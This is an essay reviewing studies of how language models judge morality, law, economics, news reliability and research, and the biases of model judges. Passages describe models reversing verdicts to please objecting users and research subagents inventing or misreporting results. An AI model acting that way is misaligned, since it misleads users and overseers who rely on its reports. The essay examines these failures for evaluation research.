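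These tests are hard to grade. Expert philosophers are slow and expensive, and a model grader may miss the same features as the model it's grading. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids these problems by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features when a tester changes details that shouldn't matter. Its cases cover different kinds of moral concern and social settings ranging from close to distant.

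A tester can run such a check on thousands of cases without an answer key. It can show that a model is unreliable, for instance if it mentions the cheques when the mother lives in Leeds but not when she lives in York. But the check would not catch a model that overlooks the cheques wherever she lives.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning about a dilemma rather than its verdict, since several verdicts may be defensible. The benchmark has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria. Experts wrote the criteria, which include considerations a good answer should identify, trade-offs it should weigh, and things it should avoid. For the daughter with the emails, one criterion might be that the answer considers what her mother would want, and another that it doesn't tell her to take over the bank account in secret. A smaller set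 of 150 examples tests whether models can reason within five major ethical theories.

Neither a model's size nor its results on mathematics, programming and science tests predicted how well it did on MoReBench, so a model that can prove theorems does not necessarily give good advice.

A model can earn many of a rubric's marks by mentioning everything, which has little to do with judgement. The models in Ghiasvand and colleagues' study did much the same when they covered composition, lighting and mood for nearly every photograph. Criteria for things to avoid help, but only where an expert foresaw the particular error. A wise friend might tell the daughter only "Ring the bank before you ring your cousin", and would score badly on a checklist of 23 items for leaving out twenty sound considerations that wouldn't change what she does.

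A rubric also grades the reasoning that a model writes down, which may not be what produced its verdict.

### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

Some of the most widely reported evidence for moral expertise in models comes from people's ratings of their advice. In a 2025 study by Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, cited by Snoswell and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than replies in The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column.

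The result shows that a model can write advice that people find thoughtful, which matters if they are going to follow it. But the raters hadn't lived with the problem or tried either answer, so they could judge only how good the advice sounded. A columnist also has to be brief and to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem, whereas a model can devote its whole reply to sounding balanced and kind. And everyone who writes to a newspaper for advice has already decided what the problem is.

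Ratings may also depend on who people think wrote the advice. *A moral Turing test* examined how people's agreement with a moral judgement is affected by its source and by what they believe the source to be. In the study, 153 people saw answers to moral dilemmas from humans and from two older GPT-3.5 models. Each answer included a yes or no and a written justification.

Researchers could find out what raters notice by planting mistakes in good replies, for example by removing the one consideration that ought to decide the case while keeping the length and tone the same. If the ratings didn't fall, they would mostly be measuring style.

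### Judges, precedent and sympathy

Law is better suited than ethics to testing judgement, because it has rules about which considerations should count. For example, a court should take account of earlier decisions on the same point, and it shouldn't acquit defendants because they seem likeable.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with real judges by repeating an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 31 US federal judges considered a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* traces to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Each judge saw one version. Posner and Saran gave all four to GPT-4o.

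Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had shown a similar pattern, but sympathy influenced the federal judges and precedent made little difference to them. Posner and Saran tried instructing the model to decide more like a human judge, without success.

The human half of the comparison is thin. Splitting 31 judges by precedent leaves groups of about 15 and 16. If about half the judges in each group affirmed the decision, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

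√(0.25/15 + 0.25/16) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points, so precedent could have made a fairly large difference without the experiment detecting it. Posner and Saran could run GPT-4o as often as they liked, which makes its pattern much clearer. But a hundred runs of one model are still the decisions of one judge.

A 2026 follow-up examined rules and standards. A rule might apply the law of the state where an accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the state with the closest connection. The GPT model followed the law consistently under both. Human judges followed it more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they made errors even with the rule.

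### Whether following precedent is good judgement

Posner calls the model's behaviour formalist, meaning that it sticks to legal rules, and the judges' behaviour realist, meaning that they also respond to considerations such as fairness and sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the defendant's character influenced the judges only at the margins. A *Washington Post* writer quoted by the law school suggested that the first experiment showed either how fallible judges are or how wise they are.

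The model does well by the roadmap's standard, because it responded to something that should affect the decision and ignored something that shouldn't. Anyone who counts this against the model needs to explain why being likeable should improve a war criminal's chance on appeal. Mercy has a place in sentencing, but it doesn't bear on whether the law was correctly applied.

The judges can still be defended in part. A lawyer's skill lies largely in seeing when a new case differs from an old one in a way that matters. Suppose a court has ruled that a commander who supplied a militia with fuel was responsible for its crimes. Another commander supplied the same militia with fuel, but only for its ambulances. A clerk would apply the earlier ruling because the word "fuel" appears in both cases, but a good judge would ask why the first court thought the fuel mattered. She may first feel that the result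 is unfair and find the legal reason afterwards.

The experiment can't show whether a model has legal judgement or only applies precedent, because it varied whether the lower court had followed precedent but didn't include a precedent that a good lawyer would refuse to apply. A tester could add one, such as the ambulance case, along with a version in which the difference from the earlier case is trivial, such as the colour of the fuel trucks. A model with legal judgement would depart from the earlier ruling in the ambulance case and follow it in the other. Testers should also give both cases to judges, to see whether their sympathy helps them spot real differences or just makes them lenient.

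The model's formalism may also come from its training data. Judges' written opinions cite precedent and rarely mention that the defendant seemed like a decent man. A model trained on those opinions would learn how judges justify decisions, which isn't necessarily how they make them. Its imitation of judges would then follow the official account of judging more closely than the judges themselves do. This would also explain why the law students behaved like the model, since they learned law mostly from the same sort of text.

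Paar (2026) accepts that AI can sound exactly like a judge when it presents the facts, summarises the evidence and states the law, but argues that judging involves more than this. How much more may depend on the court's task. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes a distinction by Re and Solow-Niederman between codified justice, which routinely applies standard procedures to the facts, and equitable justice, in which judges use discretion in individual cases. A system that never departs from the rules is well suited to disputes over parking fines, but not to a custody case in which the rules failed to anticipate the family's situation.

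### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Economists also have to judge questions that evidence doesn't fully settle, such as whether a tariff does more harm than good. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with the panels of leading academic economists that the University of Chicago's Clark Center polls regularly. It used 885 propositions from 2011 to January 2026 and 45,983 responses from 179 economists. Each model chose one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", gave one or two sentences of reasoning, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

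Gürdal and Torul counted a model as correct when it gave the economists' most common answer. These are the results for the leading model from each of five companies, with the economists' abstentions left out of the "Uncertain" column:

| | Gave the most common answer | Answered "Uncertain" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 19.9% | 6.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 12.2% | 8.04 |
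| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 32.9% | 6.49 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 8.1% | 7.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 0.7% | 8.41 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | 25.6% | 5.78 |

Thirteen of the 15 models gave the most common answer more often than the economists did. As with the word-counting program that matched the editors, this doesn't make the models better economists. Some matches are also easy to get. Excluding abstentions, about 41% of the economists' answers were "Agree", so a program that always answered "Agree" would match that share without using any economics.

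The models almost never chose "Strongly Agree", which the economists chose 13.1% of the time. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the training that makes models cautious. The models therefore lose marks on questions where most economists have strong views, but their answers are usually close. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of the economists' most common answer 96.6% of the time.

### What happens when the economists disagree

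The models did worse on recent propositions, mainly because these were more often contested. About 74% of the yearly increase in error disappeared once Gürdal and Torul took account of how far the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text.

They may be right, but some of the decline would happen to anyone. An economist picked at random gives the most common answer 80% of the time when 80% of economists choose it, but only 40% of the time when 40% do, even though her judgement is no worse. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that on divided questions their measure does not distinguish agreeing with the largest group from being right.

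The models agreed with each other more often than economists did, even on disputed questions. On the one-third of questions where economists disagreed least, two models gave the same answer 79.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for two economists. On the one-third where economists disagreed most, the figures were 61.0% for models and 31.2% for economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Someone who asks three chatbots about a disputed tax may therefore get something closer to one independent opinion than to three.

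The study gives reasons to doubt that the models agree because they have found the right answers to questions that divide economists. All 15 models matched economists on the American panel more often than those on the European one. Thirteen also agreed slightly more often with Nobel laureates than with other economists on the same question, by about two percentage points for four of the five models in the table. The laureates may be right more often, or people may write more about their views.

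A good judge should also be less confident when experts are divided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence most on such questions, while Grok 4.1 hardly lowered it. Grok 4.1 also had the highest average confidence in the table and the lowest score. On a standard measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, 13 of the 15 models did better than the economists. But the measure penalises economists who are confident in a minority view, because it counts them as wrong even if they turn out to be right.

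Gürdal and Torul checked for memorised answers by testing whether two older models did worse on propositions published just after their training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, which suggests that it relied partly on answers it had seen. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no clear change. That is consistent with real generalisation, but as Gürdal and Torul note, failing to find a drop in performance doesn't prove that there was none. They also ran most of the models without their extended reasoning modes, though these might have helped on the harder questions.

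Some disputes among economists are about forecasts, such as next year's inflation, so the outcome eventually settles them. A tester could ask models about contested forecasts before the outcomes are known and check the answers later. If the models always sided with the majority and the dissenting economists were often right, the models' high scores for agreement would be much weaker evidence of judgement.

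## Studies of how models reach their verdicts

A model and an economist can agree that a tariff does more harm than good even if only one of them weighed the evidence and the other recognised the sort of thing economists say. Some studies therefore take the verdict as given and examine what produced it. This matters in principle, as Block's lookup table shows, and in practice, because whatever produced this verdict will also produce the next one.

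### Changing the cue and the substance

In a hypothetical example, a tester gives an AI judge 2,000 short arguments and asks whether each one proves its conclusion. The judge approves 70% of them. When she puts a famous philosopher's name above the same arguments, it approves 82%. When she removes the name and deletes a necessary step from each argument, it approves 68%.

This judge responds much more to the name than to the argument. The name raised approval by 12 points, while deleting a key step lowered it by only 2. The gap is wider as a share of the verdicts that could have changed in each direction. The judge had rejected 600 arguments, and the name moved a net 240 of them (40%) to approval. It had approved 1,400, and deleting the step moved a net 40 of those (about 3%) to rejection.

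With 100 arguments instead of 2,000, the standard error of each difference would be about 6 or 7 points, too large to rule out that the missing step mattered as much as the name.

A more charitable explanation for the 2 points is that a reader who knows the subject well may fill in a missing step without noticing, as mathematicians do with each other's proofs. The tester should therefore also try replacing the step with a false one, which a competent reader should reject. For comparison, she should also make a harmless edit, such as deleting a step that doesn't matter.

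*BiasScope* (2026) has names for both of this judge's faults. Authority bias is relying on famous people, institutions or phrases like "studies show" instead of checking the content. Fallacy-oversight bias is checking only whether the conclusion is right and missing bad reasoning that led to it.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether information about a statement's source changes how models judge it. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) assessed 4,800 statements on 24 topics, with and without being told who had written them. According to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, the verdicts were biased only when the researchers revealed the source or author. Since the label was what changed, it must have caused the difference.

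*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, by contrast, found no bias towards authors' institutions when models predicted the rank of journal each paper belonged in. But the models also avoided the top and bottom quarters of the ranking and put most papers in the middle, which left little room for a prestigious hospital to affect the prediction.

### Loru and colleagues on news outlets

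In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, October 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues make a much broader claim about how models judge. They gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked each model to classify every outlet as reliable or unreliable, place it politically, and list keywords that explained its verdict. The prompt didn't define "reliable".

The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sites on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35%.

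A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, also has a middle category. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with low or high credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three-quarters of those in the middle category as unreliable.

Loru and colleagues conclude that models may reach expert-like verdicts through word associations and "statistical priors" (expectations formed from the training text) rather than by reasoning about the case. They call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when something sounds plausible but nobody has verified it. Their evidence comes from the models' keywords, their behaviour when they saw only a web address, and the pattern of their errors.

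### Whether the evidence supports word association

The models explained their verdicts with words for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting when outlets were reliable, and with "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias" when they were unreliable. When asked to pick out homepage words that had influenced them, they often chose "local news" for reliable outlets and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised the content overlapped a good deal between the two groups, which suggests that the outlets covered similar subjects in different ways.

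The models' keywords don't tell us much about how the models reached their verdicts, because anyone asked for keywords will give them, however they reached their verdict. A NewsGuard analyst who spent a day on a site that invents vaccine deaths and then had to explain her rating in five keywords would probably write "misinformation" and "conspiracy" too. The study has no expert keywords to compare with the models', and it describes the keywords as indirect evidence.

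Keywords have also proved to be poor evidence of how models reach their verdicts in other fields. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), models scored transcripts for signs of anxiety and depression and named the words that justified each score. Models that gave similar scores named very different words. For depression, the average overlap between two models' lists was between 0.07 and 0.17, where 1 would mean identical lists. About a fifth of the keywords from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, weren't in the transcript at all, and "erm" appeared often in the models' lists.

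*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) found something similar in keyword counts done by researchers. The counts linked negative content with emphatic certainty, but language models' assessments of the same material linked it with hedging. The counts had only picked up people's tendency to use serious words for serious topics.

The results from web addresses are better evidence. Loru and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines how many of the outlets given a label deserve it with how many of the deserving ones receive it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77, so seeing the page hardly helped it. (A program that called every outlet reliable would score 0.68, if F1 is calculated for the reliable outlets.)

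These models have evidently learned the outlets' reputations. Experienced journalists know them too, and it is reasonable to rely on reputation, since a homepage may not show who owns a paper or how it corrects its mistakes. But the models gave their ratings without seeing the homepages, so the result doesn't show how they judge when they have the page. A researcher could test this by swapping the homepages of a respected newspaper and a site that makes up stories, while leaving the addresses unchanged, much as the earlier test attached a famous name to arguments.

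The models' errors are the best support for the association claim, because careful reading shouldn't produce them. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models may reject a sound conservative paper because it shares some vocabulary with a conspiracy site. They don't think the errors show a partisan preference. Their explanation is plausible, but the right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable may also have been closer to its pass mark. Testing the models on two versions of the same homepage, with opposite politics but the same sourcing, would separate the two explanations.

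### How the claim grew

The preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment*, said that word associations replace contextual reasoning in models. The published abstract says that models "may rely" on these associations. Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, omitted the "may" and said that models identify keywords and don't read content as a person would. One of the researchers went further in Scientific American, arguing that a model can't represent truth, form beliefs or check its output against the world.

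The experiments support the cautious version. They didn't test whether a model can represent truth, and they gave the models little opportunity to verify anything. Even the most elaborate version of the task limited them to the outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles. Professional fact-checkers leave a site to see what others say about it. An agent with a search tool could do the same, and testing one would be a fairer test of whether plausibility has replaced verification.

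*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* develops epistemia into a general theory of seven differences between human and machine judgement: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) had already complained that people who call models "just" next-token predictors rarely say which critical capacity models lack, or give evidence that they lack it. The list of seven differences at least specifies what models are said to lack, which was the first part of the complaint.

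The models' age is another limitation. Five of the six date from 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick dates from 2025. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared three other models' ratings of 47 news outlets with those of experts and of people from different political camps. That adds to the comparison of verdicts but doesn't test the association claim, and none of the three was a leading model in 2026. It is still unknown whether current models would judge by the address or the page in a swap.

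### What the human judges did

Loru and colleagues also gave the same task to fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing news and to a team of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the agents chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them. For each outlet, they then looked at the homepage and up to two articles, rated the outlet on the chosen criteria, and decided whether it was reliable.

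On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups judged, the agents caught every unreliable one but wrongly rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no meaningful connection with NewsGuard's. Of the outlets that people trusted, the agents rated 77% unreliable.

Both the agents and the people ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to emotive language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues connect this with two well-known human faults, the tendencies to find statements truer when they are fluent and when they are repeated. They also cite an analysis of 67 studies, with more than 195,000 participants, that found people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

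In this experiment, people relied more on surface cues than the models did, at least judging by what they said mattered to them. Loru and colleagues still suggest that people chose accuracy because they understood and analysed content, while the models chose it because of associations learned in training. But both groups put it at the top of a list before reading anything, and that ranking can't show what either group did afterwards. Asking NewsGuard's analysts to do the task would have helped, because fifty untrained people are a poor example of the judgement that models supposedly lack.

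### The order of the answers

Position bias, a preference for the first or second answer regardless of content, is the simplest fault to test for because swapping the answers changes only their order.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing every pair in both orders. A judge with no overall preference for a position would choose the first answer exactly half the time. These are the distances from that 50% for some of the judges:

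| Judge | Distance from 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The two most biased judges were also among the most consistent when they repeated the test. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so developers who check only whether a judge repeats its verdicts will miss the bias.

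A judge's biases can also cancel out in an overall figure if the judge favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. But when the researchers looked at each question separately, the order of the answers had a significant effect on 24 of the 29.

The bias depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of those 29 questions, but mostly favoured the second when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a modest figure in the table, did much worse on the summaries. Its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases, and it favoured the second position in 794 of these and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, with no strong preference for either position.

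*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is pronounced in small models and in languages other than English, much weaker in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering. It counts DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode among the models with almost no bias, yet that model is close to the bottom of the table above. The difference may be due to the tasks. The paper used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, where long reasoning can often find the right answer, but there may be no right answer when comparing two decent chatbot replies.

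*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order in which two answers appear matters most when they are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this could happen even if the size of the bias never changed. Suppose coming first adds 0.4 to an answer's score. If two answers are equally good, the judge will pick the first one 60% of the time. If one is better by 3, the judge will pick it 97% of the time when it comes first and 93% when it comes second. The same bias changes far more verdicts when the answers are close in quality, so a judge can have it and still respond mainly to quality.

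Letting the judge call a tie also helps. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), when position was the only difference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek in all 400. But a judge that calls every close pair a tie is no use for choosing between them.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that in one widely used set of older verdicts by GPT-4, which tended to favour the second answer, one model's answers had been shown second far more often than first. This gave the model an undeserved advantage, and collecting more verdicts with the same imbalance would only have made that advantage look more certain.

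Order affects people's judgements too. An editor probably doesn't read the fortieth manuscript of the day the way she read the first, and she can't forget the pile and reread it in reverse order. A model can judge the same pair twice, once in each order, with no memory of the first time, so this fault is much easier to correct in models than in people.

### Length, citations and polish

Early studies found that model judges favored long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for each judge.

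The lack of correlation with length is encouraging, but it was found using a single set of instructions, and it doesn't rule out a preference for length. If the longer answers in a test happen to be slightly worse, a judge that favours length could still show no correlation, because the two effects would cancel out. Adding empty sentences to an answer and asking the judge again would be a more direct test. Length does still seem to matter in some tasks. In the photo critique study, every judge favoured the models' critiques less when they were shorter, although the judges disagreed about other things.

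Subtler cues may have kept more of their influence on judges than length has. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* argues that judges respond to the look of a cited source, not just to the extra words a citation adds. A citation is a good reason to prefer an answer if the source supports the claim, but an irrelevant reference would sway a judge that hasn't checked just as much.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, make a related distinction between analytical form (whether a text looks like careful analysis) and epistemic function (whether it does what careful analysis is meant to do). They scored 3,563 peer reviews of research papers on nine textual features. Reviews by AI agents scored higher than reviews by people, but length and venue explained most of the gap, and the two groups hadn't reviewed the same papers. A review can have numbered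 objections and a measured tone and still miss an error that invalidates the paper. To detect this, researchers would have to plant errors in papers and compare which ones the reviewers found.

### Whether models favour their own work

Several studies have reported that model judges prefer their own answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* also found that GPT-4 favoured models from its own company.

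It's hard to show that a model is biased when it prefers its own answers, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several ways researchers have tried to adjust for quality. One is to use questions with known answers and look only at the cases where the judge got the question wrong and its rival got it right. If the judge still picks its own answer, that suggests bias.

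Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no preference for its own work. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge voted for the replacement.

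On a set of reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time on average. It favoured other models' wrong answers nearly as often, so its preference for its own was only 6.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar initial rate, 33.5%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers more than its own. Across all the experiments, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

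In one set of open-ended tasks, the unexplained part was zero or less for the three smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, but 4.9 points for the version with 7 billion parameters, 9.2 for 14 billion and 11.9 for 32 billion. Other models had decided which answers were worse in those tasks, so the larger judges may sometimes have been right to disagree with them. The judges were also mostly older models, and newer ones could behave differently.

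The remaining preference might come from familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* cites work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of an answer and the data used in the judge's later training both affect self-preference. If familiarity is the cause, a model may favour its own writing without recognising it as its own.

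### When the user objects

A judge may also change a verdict because somebody is unhappy with it. To measure this, a tester needs to know how often the verdict would have changed anyway. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a more random one. So a model that changes 30% of its verdicts after "I disagree, look again" might have changed just as many after "look again" alone.

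Which verdicts change also matters. Suppose a model gets 80 verdicts out of 100 right, and a user objects to every one without giving a reason. The model reverses 24 of the 80 right verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. It reversed wrong verdicts at a higher rate (50% against 30%), so it apparently had some information about which ones were likely to be wrong. But it now has only 66 right, because it started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

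If users object only when they have spotted a real mistake, a model improves its answers by giving way. A model that has mostly encountered such users could reasonably treat any objection as evidence of a mistake. Its error would be to assume that every user's objections are this reliable. Preference training could encourage that assumption if the people comparing answers tend to choose the ones that agree with them.

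### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most model judges can explain their verdicts, and their explanations usually sound sensible. A tester can check whether a verdict depended on a stated reason by removing the feature it refers to. If the stated reason for choosing B is that it cites its sources, the tester can delete the citations and run the judge again. If the judge still chooses B, the citations weren't needed for that verdict.

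An explanation can give a false reason or leave out the real one. In the example of the famous philosopher, the tester could read the judge's explanations for the arguments it approved only because of the name. If they praised clarity and rigour and never mentioned the name, they would not show why the judge approved those arguments.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes between noticing a cue and using it. Judges that chose an answer with citations described it as better supported or easier to verify, but some judges also mentioned the citations when they declared a tie. A researcher who searched explanations for the word "source" would therefore find it in cases where the citations hadn't led the judge to prefer either answer. This is another reason to be careful with Loru and colleagues' keywords.

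A model's written reasoning can affect its verdict only if it comes first, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes. Experimenters can test whether it does by inserting a mistake partway through the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the verdict never changes, it probably doesn't depend on the reasoning. Even reasoning that affects the verdict may not make it fairer. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that asking model judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference.

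People's explanations of their own judgements aren't very reliable either. Dreyfus's experienced driver recites a rule that she stopped following years ago, and a judge who felt sorry for a defendant may write an opinion entirely about precedent. But a tester can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a judge, so in this respect it is easier to find out why a model reached a verdict than why a person did.

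### Looking for quality inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. *Beyond the Surface*, for example, looks for the mechanism of self-preference in the judge's attention, the part of the network that determines how much each piece of text influences the processing of the others. It would be more ambitious to find an internal representation of quality, a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model reads something good.

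In one sense, every reward model has an internal representation of quality. It calculates its score from its internal activity, so if the score predicts what raters like, that activity must contain information about what they like. It is harder to tell whether a pattern in that activity represents quality or something that usually accompanies it.

An experimenter could take a few thousand pairs of story openings that good editors have compared and record a model's activity as it reads each opening. The experimenter would then fit a simple formula, called a probe, to predict from that activity which opening the editors preferred. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the activity contains information that predicts the editors' choices. But the probe might be relying on sentence length, and the model might never use the pattern when it gives a verdict.

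She could address the first worry by testing the probe on other kinds of work. If a probe fitted to short stories also picked out the better posters and the better proofs, its success would be hard to explain as word counting. She could address the second by artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern and checking whether the verdicts changed. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with the emotion-like patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's behaviour changed.

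A pattern that passed both tests would be good evidence that the model has a general standard and applies it. It would also be strong evidence against the idea that the model only retrieves other people's verdicts, and would help with the facsimile problem in a way that reading the model's answers can't. It wouldn't show that the model enjoys the story, or that its standard is a good one. A pattern that represents "what raters usually like" would pass the same tests, except on work that is popular but not good, or good but not popular. Failing to find such a pattern would prove little, because the information could be spread across the network in a form that a simple probe misses.

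A representation like this would help show whether a model that changes its answer has also changed its assessment. Suppose a model prefers opening A but switches to B when the user objects. If the internal pattern now favours B as well, the user has changed the model's assessment. If it still favours A, the model has kept its assessment and changed its answer to please her.

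## Model judgement in use, and when the difference matters

In a test, a model usually gives one verdict on a case that somebody else prepared. An agent working on a research project for a week has to reach hundreds of verdicts, and each one affects what it sees next. When an experiment fails, for instance, the agent has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was bad.

### Two research projects

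In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't have seen the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate allowance for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

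One question was whether developers can split a model's personality into traits and adjust each one by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old, and the agent had to design an alarm that would detect the loss but ignore harmless differences.

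The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, and similar to the ones they themselves had started with. But they rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1.

On the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist, which one of the original authors called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

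### Which failures were failures of judgement

Some of the agents' mistakes had little to do with judgement. For example, both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, apparently because the agents lost track of their instructions over several days.

Concluding from six failures that an alarm is impossible is different, because no rule sets how many attempts must fail before a researcher should stop believing in an idea. That number depends on how good the attempts were, and the agent had mostly tested its ideas on data it had altered.

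The agents' response to criticism is the clearest failure of judgement. They could send drafts to a subagent (a separate run of the model) that acted as a reviewer, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, including the serious one that the agent had picked its examples by hand. But the agents gave that objection about as much weight as the many minor ones alongside it. They mostly added caveats to the papers instead of collecting the better data they needed.

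Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity, or an inability to let go of an early belief. They could help separate the first two explanations by telling the agent which objection matters most. If it then designs a better study, it had lacked only the judgement to pick out the objection. If it adds another caveat, it probably doesn't know how to solve the problem.

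The agents were good at giving up their initial, more attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, which is part of what Smith asked of a system that judges. The main agent also caught all five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. But the agents changed their minds too easily on weak evidence.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, though it managed its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Newer models may do better, and the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in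 AI research.

### Models as reviewers

The same experiment shows how models perform as peer reviewers. The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, which matched the human experts' decision. But its ratings were too generous. It mostly returned "Weak Reject", where the experts gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its praise in their final reports, although the other tools had been much harsher.

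Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. They could find out by giving the same reviewers the original authors' papers, without saying who wrote them.

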